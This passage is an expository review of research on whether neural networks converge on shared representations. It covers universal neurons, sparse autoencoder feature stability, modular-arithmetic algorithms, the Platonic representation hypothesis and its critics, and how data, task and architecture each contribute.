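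The universal neurons were much easier to understand than the rest. Many respond to one particular word. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet have a neuron that responds most to the letter itself and somewhat less to words beginning with it. Other neurons respond when the previous token contains a comma, or to negation, medical text, or places in Canada. Some have a recognisable effect on the output, such as making every year between 1700 and 2050 more likely as the next token. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which followed five GPT-2 models through training, reports that universal neurons appear early, that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages, and that switching them off makes the model's predictions significantly worse.

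Superposition could explain why so few neurons match. Suppose one network has a separate neuron for each feature, while another has a neuron that mixes n unrelated features equally. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show that the mixed neuron's correlation with the neuron for any one of those features is 1/√n. That is 0.58 for three features and 0.5 for four. Two networks could therefore have learned the same features and still fail a test that requires correlations above 0.5. Longon and colleagues also demonstrated this mismatch in two very small networks, trained from different seeds to store 64 artificial features in 32 neurons. Both learned nearly all the features, but hardly any neuron in one network mixed them in the same way as a neuron in the other.

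### Features from sparse autoencoders

If neurons mix features, researchers need to separate the features before comparing networks. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary. They treat each direction as a feature, hoping that it represents one property rather than a mix of several.

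Networks do tend to look more alike when they are compared by their autoencoder features instead of their neurons. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of image networks from different seeds and found that the features matched better than the neurons in the deep layers of both architectures they tried. In an intermediate layer of one architecture, the features matched worse. They also allow that an autoencoder may create some of the agreement instead of uncovering it.

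In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared language models such as Google's Gemma 1 and Gemma 2. They paired features that were active on the same tokens and tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models. In the middle layers, the arrangements were much more similar than under random pairing. But Lan and colleagues first discarded pairs that responded mainly to tokens such as punctuation and spaces, and kept only pairs that shared at least one keyword. This filtering raised the scores considerably, so the result applies to a selected subset of the features found in each model. *Towards Universality* (2024) extended the search for common features to Mamba, whose architecture is quite different from the transformer's.

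All of these comparisons depend on the autoencoder giving consistent results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. Both were trained on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its best counterpart in the other dictionary pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7), both in the weights that detect the feature and in those that write it back. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B, a larger model with a larger dictionary. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in no other.

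Low overlap between the features of two networks is therefore hard to interpret, since the features that two autoencoders find in a single network can overlap nearly as little. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a layer's activity, but that we should not treat it as a list of the features the network uses. Many of the unshared features had sensible descriptions, so a feature can make sense to a person and still be missing from another autoencoder's dictionary.

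### Why the dictionaries differ

Later estimates range from almost no agreement to agreement on most features, partly because researchers use different autoencoders and different standards for a match. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) required two features to be highly similar and each other's nearest neighbours, and found that only 1.1% to 3.9% matched across seeds. Agreement also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of the features matched closely, and with 50 million, 29% did. Yet the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activity well without having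 settled on particular features.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of which features recur. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. The stable features more often stood for phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related meanings. The unstable ones were rarer and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for their rarity.

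Together, the unstable features from one seed covered much the same region of activation space as those from another, so they were not just noise. Only the individual directions differed, as in two maps of the same town with their grids turned at different angles. To test whether this could produce the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which they confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but a feature they found in the plane reappeared with another seed only about a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues had found the same pattern in image networks in 2015, where groups of neurons covered the same space although the individual neurons differed.

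More training reduced the instability, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the model's activity less well.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Nearly all the stability disappeared, so the stable features reflect something GPT-2 acquired in training. Automatically written descriptions of the random network's features could still score well, which is a reason not to rely on a plausible label alone. The study varied only the autoencoder, so it measures how reliably we can find the features of one GPT-2. A second GPT-2 trained from another seed might have different features.

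### Networks that learn arithmetic

Nobody has a correct list of a language model's features to check an autoencoder against. Small mathematical tasks avoid this problem because we can work out the possible methods and then see which one a network uses. One such task is modular addition, in which a network learns to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Experiments usually use a clock with a prime number of hours, p, such as 59 or 113.

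One method places the numbers on a circle. The network represents the number a by the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers go round in order, and with k = 5 each number is five places on from the last. The network then multiplies the coordinates of its two inputs and combines the products:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,

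sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

The network adds the two angles and gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum. It usually does this for several frequencies w and adds up the scores, so that the correct answer scores clearly higher than its neighbours.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock and found that some networks use another, which they called the pizza. A pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, which requires only addition. The midpoint is

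cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The bracket on the right gives a direction that depends only on the sum. On a clock face, the midpoints of 9 and 5, 8 and 6, and 3 and 11 all lie on the line from 1 to 7. Each of these pairs adds up to 2 on the clock, so the network can find the answer from the line on which the midpoint falls.

The factor in front makes this method weak for some pairs of numbers. If the two numbers are opposite each other, like 10 and 4, their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line and so doesn't identify the answer. With a prime number of hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and for those a single circle gives a very weak answer. The network compensates by using several frequencies, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. In a clock network, the strength of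 the answer doesn't depend on how far apart the two numbers are, so researchers can use this difference to tell which method a network has learned.

Zhong and colleagues found that, with the same training data, small differences in a network's settings or starting weights could change which of the two methods it learned. Some networks used both at once. This suggests that a task and a dataset do not always determine even the algorithm a network learns.

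Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a more general version of the task. A group is a set of operations that can be done one after another, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network takes two operations, a and b, and must output the single operation, ab, that has the same effect as both together. One solution assigns each operation a matrix, written ρ(a) for operation a, so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. With suitable matrices, the score is highest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and this method becomes the clock.

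Most groups allow several such assignments, and a network doesn't need all of them, just as it doesn't need every frequency in modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks of different architectures consistently used this general method, but the assignments each network used and the order in which it learned them were arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues cite the study as "mixed evidence" for universality, the same description Chughtai and colleagues gave.

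More recent work has found more in common between the methods. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that, at a more abstract level, clock and pizza networks carry out the same procedure, in which each group of neurons narrows down the answer and the network combines the results. The Chinese remainder theorem works similarly. If a number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. For mathematical groups in general, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) took a step towards reconciling Chughtai and colleagues' account with a rival one by finding structure in the networks that was missing from both accounts.

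Both descriptions of the arithmetic networks can be correct. The networks share a general strategy but carry it out differently, so whether they have learned "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail we require. The claim that data fix a learner's concepts also has to specify a level of detail, and it becomes easier to defend but less informative as that level becomes more abstract.

### What 162 vision networks have in common

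In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far. They showed 22,248 photographs, twelve for each of 1,854 kinds of object, to 162 image networks with different architectures, objectives and training data. They then broke each network's similarity structure into parts, to avoid matching neurons.

For each network, they made a table S of the similarity between every two photographs, measured near the network's output. They then looked for a table W, with one row for each photograph, 50 columns and no negative numbers, such that W multiplied by its transpose was as close as possible to S. Each column of W is a dimension, which assigns every photograph a number. One dimension might give high numbers to photographs of animals and another to photographs of red things. Two photographs count as similar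 if they score highly on the same dimensions. Because the photographs are the same for every network, they could directly compare dimensions from different networks.

Mahner and colleagues paired the dimensions of every two networks one to one and calculated how closely each dimension matched its partners on average. After a correction for chance, a score of 1 would mean that a dimension reappeared perfectly in every other network. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The analysis doesn't give identical dimensions each time, even on the same network, and such repeats typically scored 0.84. Even the most widely shared dimension was therefore well below the highest score the method could be expected to give. Untrained networks scored close to 0.

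Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions to find out what the dimensions stood for. People could find no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. In 80% of the most universal, they saw a shared kind of object or a shared meaning, sometimes together with a shared appearance. The twelve photographs of each kind of object also tended to have similar scores on the more universal dimensions. This suggests that networks share not only curve detectors but also groupings such as animals and food. The choice of photographs may have contributed to this agreement, because the collection consists of everyday objects sorted by kind.

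Neither a network's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted how universal its dimensions were. Mahner and colleagues also compared networks that differed mainly in architecture, or mainly in training data, and found no clear effect of either. The training objective made no clear difference in most comparisons. The exception was a set of 25 networks of the same design, each trained on a different visual task. Those trained to recognise objects and scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise from an image. Several of the other comparisons involved only nine to twelve networks, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The study therefore shows that no single design choice accounts for the shared dimensions, but not that design makes no difference.

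Networks with more universal dimensions also better predicted activity in the part of a macaque's brain that responds to objects, and which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out. Mahner and colleagues suggest that the shared dimensions may reflect the visual world itself. They acknowledge that their networks were mostly built for tasks that people find useful, which could also explain why the dimensions are shared.

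Low-level visual features and broad groupings of objects recur across image networks, and general strategies recur across networks that do arithmetic. Individual neurons mostly do not recur, nor do the particular frequencies that a network uses to add. It is less clear how much these differences matter. In Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders, the features that varied with the random seed contributed little to GPT-2's predictions. In the vision networks, however, the dimensions found in only one network, most of which made no sense to human observers, did about as much as the shared dimensions to determine which photographs that network represented as similar.

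## Do networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text come to agree?

Agreement between an image network and a language model would be better evidence for the convergence argument than agreement between two image networks, because peculiarities of photographs can't explain it. The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts that the two kinds of network will agree, and that their agreement will increase as they improve.

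### Huh and colleagues' evidence

Huh and colleagues expect that as a network trains on more data and more tasks, it will need more information about the events behind its data. Networks trained only on photographs and networks trained only on text should then come to represent those events similarly. Researchers can test this idea without knowing what the final representation looks like, because it implies that the representations of good networks should resemble one another more than those of poor networks do.

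Huh and colleagues first tested this on 78 image networks. They tested each network on 19 classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the network did at least 80% as well as the best of the 78. They grouped the networks by how many tasks they solved and measured nearest-neighbour agreement within each group on 1,000 photographs of places. The networks that solved most tasks agreed closely, while the weak ones agreed much less. However, 49 of the 78 were small networks of one design trained on many different image collections, some of them synthetic, so the weak networks may have differed partly because of their training images.

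Huh and colleagues compared image networks with language models using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each image network and language model, they calculated the nearest-neighbour score (k = 10) between every layer of one and every layer of the other, and kept the highest.

Agreement with the image networks rose roughly linearly with how well a language model predicted text. Better image networks also agreed more with the language models. CLIP agreed with the language models most among the image networks, as expected, since it was trained on pictures together with their captions. Its agreement fell after further training to classify labelled photographs. In another test, with different pictures, agreement rose as the captions became more detailed.

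The highest score was only 0.16, so on average the two networks shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" discussed why networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text might never fully agree. No description fully conveys what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no picture clearly expresses a belief in freedom of speech. The paper's mathematical argument assumes that every observation preserves all the information about the event behind it, which captions don't. The researchers therefore suggested a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which agreement is limited by the networks' capacity and by how much information the two kinds of data share. They had not seen the same convergence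 in robotics, and they did not expect it in systems built for a single narrow task. They also acknowledged that AI researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could by itself produce some of the convergence.

### How good is a score of 0.16?

A score of 1 is an unrealistic standard, since even two image networks don't come close to it. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) provides better ones. On the same Wikipedia items, two image networks or two language models can reach about 0.5. CLIP's picture and text parts, which are trained to represent a picture and its caption similarly, score 0.20. The two parts of SigLIP 2, a later network of the same general type, score 0.08. DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B, an image network and a language model that were trained separately, reached 0.14. Huh and colleagues' highest score of 0.16 is therefore not far below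 the agreement between CLIP's two parts, but only about a third of what two networks of the same kind can reach.

The short, noisy Wikipedia captions also lower the score. On two collections with captions that people wrote to describe the pictures, separately trained image and language networks scored above 0.3, which was higher than CLIP's score but well below the score for two networks of the same kind. The agreement was mostly between later layers, and about 100 of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions were enough to preserve most of it.

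How a text network learns also affects its agreement with image networks. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, trained a fairly small text network to give similar representations to different descriptions of the same scene. On the Wikipedia items, its agreement with DINOv2, an image network that learns without labels or captions, was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. The small network had learned from text that accompanied images on the web, which probably helped. The training method also mattered, since a network that predicted the next word on the same text needed 900 million samples to reach a level that the new method reached with 21.6 million. So 0.16 is not a limit on a text network's agreement with an image network, and making a language model larger is an inefficient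 way to raise the score.

### How size can inflate a score

Larger language models are usually better, so an increase in agreement as models improve supports the hypothesis only if size doesn't raise the agreement score in some other way. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways it does.

One is the width of the layers, meaning the number of neurons in them, which mainly affects measures such as CKA. Suppose that two layers contain nothing but unrelated random numbers. An item's inner product with itself is a sum of squares, so it is large in a wide layer. In its inner product with another item, positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The tables of inner products for both layers then have large numbers on the diagonal and relatively small ones everywhere else, so they look alike although the layers have nothing in common.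 With n items and d neurons in each layer, the CKA score comes out at roughly

d / (n + d).

For 1,024 items, this is about 0.06 when the layers have 64 neurons and 0.5 when they have 1,024. The widest layers in Huh and colleagues' comparison had about eight times as many neurons as there were items. The formula assumes random numbers, so it doesn't give the actual inflation for real representations. But Gröger and colleagues proved that, in a simple model where two layers share something, the score approaches 1 as the layers get wider, however little they share. The nearest-neighbour score mostly avoids this problem, because the score expected by chance, k/(n − 1), does not depend on the width.

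The other is depth, which affects the nearest-neighbour score as well. Researchers who report the best match among many pairs of layers will find a better one by luck if they have more pairs to search. If chance scores vary around an average μ with a spread of about σ, the expected maximum over M pairs can be as high as

μ + Cσ√(log M),

where C is a constant. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while a 40-layer network and an 80-layer network have 3,200.

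To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures. They calculate the score for every pair of layers again and keep the highest, exactly as in the original analysis. Repeating this hundreds of times shows what scores the same two networks can get when there is no connection between the pictures and the text. If s is the real score and τ is a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

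(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. To take made-up figures, a CKA score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a nearest-neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language networks from Huh and colleagues' study. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on the best rotation of one representation onto the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85.

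They also tested whether networks that agree on an item's neighbours agree on how far away those neighbours are, and found no agreement beyond chance. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are near which, but not on the overall geometry of their representations. They call this the "Aristotelian" representation hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since two networks with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse is not true.

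Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, explain how networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text could come to agree. Suppose every item has a few attributes, and a network represents the item by adding up one direction for each attribute. Two networks may both represent a canary as small, yellow and winged, but one may give more weight to colour and the other to size. Items that share many attributes will be close together in both networks, although the exact distances will differ.

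Bangachev and colleagues doubt that the behavior of random numbers explains why wider networks score higher on CKA. They found that the directions for different attributes are closer to perpendicular in wider networks. This should reduce interference between attributes, so part of the increase could reflect real agreement. The shuffling correction doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because it measures chance agreement from the networks' actual representations.

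### What happens in a larger collection

Even with shuffling to correct for chance, 1,024 items are not a demanding test. Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 Wikipedia items but searched for each item's nearest neighbours in larger collections, first of a million items and then of 15 million. Agreement between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1.

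When k is fixed, the test gets harder as the collection grows, because each network has closer candidates to choose from. For a photograph of a car and its caption, the image network may pick another car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same model of car in any pose. Ten neighbours are about the closest 1% of a collection of 1,024, but less than the closest millionth of a collection of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues instead set k to 1% of the collection, agreement hardly changed as the collection grew.

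Two networks that both process text, or both process images, can still agree on this harder test, so its difficulty alone does not explain the fall in agreement between pictures and text. Two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes had the same single nearest neighbour for about 60% of items, and this hardly changed as the collection grew to a million. For two sizes of DINOv2 the figure was between 35% and 45%. These pairs had closely related training, which favours agreement. But DINOv2 and CLIP, which learn in different ways, also kept far more of their agreement than an image network and a language model did. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores for pictures and text but did not prevent the fall. Other pairs of image and language networks gave the same result, as did comparisons of text with video and with sound.

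But part of the fall comes from the measure. In another experiment, Koepke and colleagues increased the number of generated pictures for each caption from one to twelve. The ten-neighbour score fell from 0.119 to 0.012, although CKA hardly changed. The image network's neighbour lists were now filled with other pictures of the same caption, while the language model's lists could contain only captions that belonged to different pictures. A collection of millions of pictures is likely to contain many that suit the same caption, so the score of 0.008 probably exaggerates how differently the two networks organise things.

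To see what the networks share, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet photographs with long captions and measures that stay stable as the collection grows. They compared the agreement between image and language networks with the agreement between image networks. On CKA, the image-language agreement was 83% to 92% as high. On a measure that ranks all pairs of items by distance and compares the two rankings, it was only 51% to 58% as high.

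These results differ because CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which representations vary most. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions in each network, the rankings had a correlation of 0.75, which fell to 0.55 when they added all the others. The weaker directions were not just noise, because adding them barely reduced agreement between two image networks or between two language models. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text did not seem to explain the remaining gap. Koepke and colleagues liken the networks to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the perceptual world each kind of organism inhabits.

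Their results also suggest that a language model given long descriptions arranges items within a category somewhat as an image network does. Within a single ImageNet class, where all the photographs show the same kind of thing, agreement between the rankings of image and language networks reached 77% to 85% of the standard set by image networks, which was higher than on the whole collection.

### Do newer language models agree more?

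Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the rise that Huh and colleagues had found continued in newer language models. They fitted a straight line to predict the 19 original models' agreement with DINOv2 from their test results, then applied it to 36 newer models. On tests of science, general knowledge, arithmetic and logic, its predictions were less accurate than guessing the newer models' average agreement each time. The newer models' agreement with DINOv2 had levelled off. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to what language models learn in training, one of predicting text and one of choosing a sensible continuation for a passage.

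*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports that the trend persists in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with an image network was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people and 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. Cutting the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so caption length does not fully explain the difference.

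These findings are compatible, because agreement could rise among weaker models and then level off among stronger ones. Koepke and colleagues asked whether the strongest models continue the trend seen in older ones, while the later study measured a correlation across models that included an older, weaker family. Neither study found that newer models that are better at arithmetic agree more with image networks, although Huh and colleagues had found a relationship in older models. This suggests that this agreement reflects knowledge of what pictures show more than general ability. However, both studies kept the image networks fixed or nearly fixed, and a better image network might allow agreement to rise further.

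### Where the critics disagree

The critics disagree about what the networks share. Gröger and colleagues say the agreement is local, because the nearest-neighbour trend survived their correction and the CKA trend mostly did not. Koepke and colleagues answer that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are too large a share of the collection to reveal anything fine-grained. In their view, this agreement is about broad categories, and it collapses when the neighbourhoods become very small.

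*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because the nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper instead uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it connects all 1,024 items, directly or indirectly, using links with the shortest possible total length. This always takes 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks have in common. After Gröger and colleagues' correction, all 204 pairs of networks scored above chance, and larger networks generally scored higher. The paper concludes that networks converge globally as well as locally, but on which items are related, not on how far apart they are.

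The evidence for global agreement is weaker than it looks, because the new measure overlaps heavily with the old one. The link from an item to its single nearest neighbour always belongs to the shortest set of links, and such links make up at least half of that set. This overlap may be why the two measures had a correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

You and colleagues' results on distance are more informative. They reduced the credit for each shared link or neighbour according to how much the two networks disagreed about its length. If D_X and D_Y are the two distances, after adjusting for overall scale, the pair counts as

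exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / t),

where a smaller t is stricter. With a 10% difference in distance, a pair counts as 0.91 when t = 1, as 0.39 when t = 0.1, and as almost nothing when t = 0.01. Average nearest-neighbour agreement fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value at these settings, and the global measure fell almost identically. Some fall was inevitable, since the last setting penalises even tiny differences. But the tendency of larger networks to agree more also became weaker as the test became stricter, and the definition of the measure did not guarantee that.

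The overall geometries may still be related. Gröger and colleagues mainly showed that global agreement doesn't clearly rise with ability, not that there is none. They also used the original Wikipedia captions. When Koepke and colleagues gave the same 1,024 pictures richer captions and applied the same correction, CKA rose from 0.66 with the shortest new captions to 0.82 with the longest.

The evidence therefore supports agreement at a coarse level. Image networks and language models group broadly the same things together, far more often than they would by chance, and they share the main directions along which those things vary. They do not generally agree on exact distances, or on which few items out of millions are closest to a given item. Evidence from pictures and text thus supports the convergence argument for broad groupings, such as cars as opposed to birds, but much less for finer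 distinctions.

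## Is the likeness due to the data, the task or the architecture?

A comparison between networks can rule out only the factors that differ between them. If two networks trained from different seeds learn similar representations, shared starting weights can't be the cause. But the networks had the same architecture, objective and training data, and any of these could be responsible. The convergence argument holds only if the data is responsible, so it depends on comparisons in which the other factors differ.

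| Comparison | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one network trained from different seeds | Starting weights, often the order of the data | Data, objective, architecture |
| Image networks of different designs trained on ImageNet | Architecture, starting weights | Data, usually the objective |
| Networks trained on the same pictures with different labels | Task | Pictures, architecture |
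| An image network and a language model | Kind of data, objective, parts of the architecture | The world that the data describe, often the transformer design |
| Untrained networks | Starting weights, details of the architecture | Broad architecture (there is no training data or objective) |

When networks that differ in several ways still learn similar concepts, none of those differences was enough to prevent it. But if the networks learn different concepts, researchers can't tell which factor caused the difference. To find out how much one factor matters, they have to change it and hold the others fixed.

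Nearly all the networks in these comparisons used some form of the same learning rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which bases each small correction to the weights on a random batch of examples. Agreement between them therefore can't show that the learning rule is unimportant.

### Sharing more of the training data

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of networks and varied how much of their training data they shared, from none to all. The two networks in a pair had the same architecture and task, and their datasets were the same size. With no overlap, both might still learn to recognise cats, but from different photographs. The researchers tested small image classifiers, a small language model, and a network that learns to compress and rebuild pictures. In nearly every case, CKA rose steadily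 as the overlap increased, even when measured on material unlike the training data.

This shows that training on the same examples makes networks more alike, but the convergence argument needs more than that. The experiment varied whether the networks saw the same photographs, but all the photographs came from the same ten classes, so the networks still learned about the same kinds of thing. The result is also a reason for caution about large language models. As Li, Vu and colleagues point out, many of them, including GPT and Llama models, learned partly from Common Crawl, an enormous copy of the web, so some of their likeness may come from training on the same pages.

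### Changing the task but not the pictures

To separate the effects of task and data, Li, Vu and colleagues made simple pictures that each combined a shape, a digit and a colour. Both networks in a pair trained on identical pictures, but the overlap between their tasks varied from pair to pair. At the lowest level of overlap, one network learned to name the shape (8 classes) and the other the digit (10 classes). At the middle level, each learned two properties, one of them shared. At the highest level, both learned all three (800 classes). CKA rose with the overlap in tasks.

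They summarised the strength of these effects by mutual information, which measures how well the overlap predicts the CKA score. It was 0.360 for overlap in examples, 0.566 for overlap in tasks, and 0.747 when both increased together. These figures don't show that the task matters more than the data, because they come from different networks and datasets, and because mutual information doesn't measure how much the score rises with overlap.

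The labels also became more detailed as the tasks became more similar. A network that names digits can discard shape and colour, while one that has to distinguish 800 combinations of digit, shape and colour must keep all three. Some of the rise in CKA may therefore come from the tasks being more demanding rather than more similar. The researchers also varied how many classes two networks had in common, and found an exception. On two collections of small photographs, networks that shared fewer classes were more alike when tested on the kind of pictures they had trained on.

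*Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the task made surprisingly little difference in most of a network. The study used a 3D graphics program to generate up to 100 million pictures, each showing one object in a random position and pose against a random background. Networks with the same architecture were then trained on the same pictures for different tasks. Some estimated how far away the object was, others estimated its position in the frame or its rotation, and others identified what kind of object it was.

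In the early and middle layers, networks trained on different tasks often differed no more than networks trained on the same task with different seeds. The networks trained on different tasks diverged in the late layers, and those trained to estimate rotation diverged most. This is consistent with Li, Vu and colleagues' result, because they compared representations from just before the final output, where Xie and colleagues also found an effect of the task.

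Xie and colleagues then varied the training data to see why the middle layers were so alike. A network that only has to estimate distance could learn to ignore the kind of object in a picture, or it could represent it anyway. They trained some networks on pictures with few kinds of object and others on pictures with the full variety, then tested how well a simple classifier could identify the kind of object from each layer. The classifier did better on the middle layers of the networks trained on more variety, although none of these networks had been trained to name objects. The networks trained on more variety were also often more similar to networks that had been trained to name objects.

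This is good evidence that the data cause some of the likeness, because the researchers changed the data and kept the task and architecture fixed. Xie and colleagues call it a partial explanation. In networks trained to name objects, greater variety in position made the middle layers better at recording position but the last two layers less sensitive to it. All their networks belonged to one family of architectures, which could also have contributed to the likeness of the early layers.

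### Objectives in existing networks

Researchers can cover many more architectures and objectives by comparing networks that others have already trained, but then they can't choose which factors vary together. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) compared 64 image networks on 23 collections of pictures to find out whether the pairs of networks most alike on one collection, say of flowers, are also the most alike on another. They calculated CKA for every pair on each collection, then correlated the scores between collections. The average correlation was 0.756, so which networks resemble each other depends partly on the pictures used to test them.

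The training objective had the clearest effect on this consistency. It was highest among self-supervised networks, which learn from pictures without labels or captions, and lowest between networks trained on labelled pictures and networks trained on pictures and text together. Architecture made little difference, and size made somewhat more. The networks trained on pictures and text were the most alike among themselves, although their likeness was less consistent than that of the self-supervised networks. The study of 162 image networks found no clear effect of the objective in most comparisons, but it measured a different property, how often particular dimensions recur.

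The training objective was also partly confounded with the training data. Only networks trained on pictures and text used the very largest collections, and every network trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, learned from labels. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that this could distort the comparison. They attribute little of the variation to the training data, but this applies to large and varied collections. Training on less varied data noticeably affected consistency.

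They also found that success at a task does not always make networks alike. Many pairs of accurate networks had quite different representations on ImageNet, but accurate networks were nearly always similar on collections restricted to one kind of thing. This may be because varied photographs offer many clues to what they show, such as the background, while telling closely related things apart requires particular details.

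### Networks that have learned nothing

If networks are already alike before training, data can't explain that part of their likeness. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared fourteen language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for versions of the same models with random weights. Usama and Chang conclude that the transformer architecture makes networks alike from the start and that training makes them less alike.

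They did not correct CKA for the inflation that wide layers can cause. With 800 items, two layers of 2,048 unrelated random numbers would score about 0.72. Training did not change the widths, but it may have reduced the inflation, which is greatest when activity varies about equally in many directions, by concentrating the variation in fewer. The figure of 0.864 is therefore an unreliable measure of how alike untrained networks are. However, nearest-neighbour overlap, which width affects much less, also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435, so the untrained models seem to have been more alike than the trained ones.

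An untrained network has learned nothing about the problems, but it still preserves some of the resemblances in its input. Two problems that share many words, or have a similar length and layout, may produce similar activity in almost any transformer. The 800 problems came from four tests with different formats, which would make this more likely. If so, the architecture would preserve resemblances already in the text without containing anything like concepts of the things the text describes.

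The likeness left after training need not be a remnant of the original likeness. Two networks might at first both group problems by wording, and later both group them by subject, but less consistently. Their similarity score would fall during training even though they had learned everything they finally agreed on. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to check whether trained networks agree on the same pairs of items as untrained networks do. The choice of measure also matters, since untrained image networks had almost no dimensions in common in the study of 162 networks.

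The fall in CKA occurs mainly in the later layers. Usama and Chang divided each trained model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict, better than by chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point, about the same as for untrained models, and 0.274 after it. So trained models seem to process a problem in similar ways at first and to differ much more as they produce an answer.

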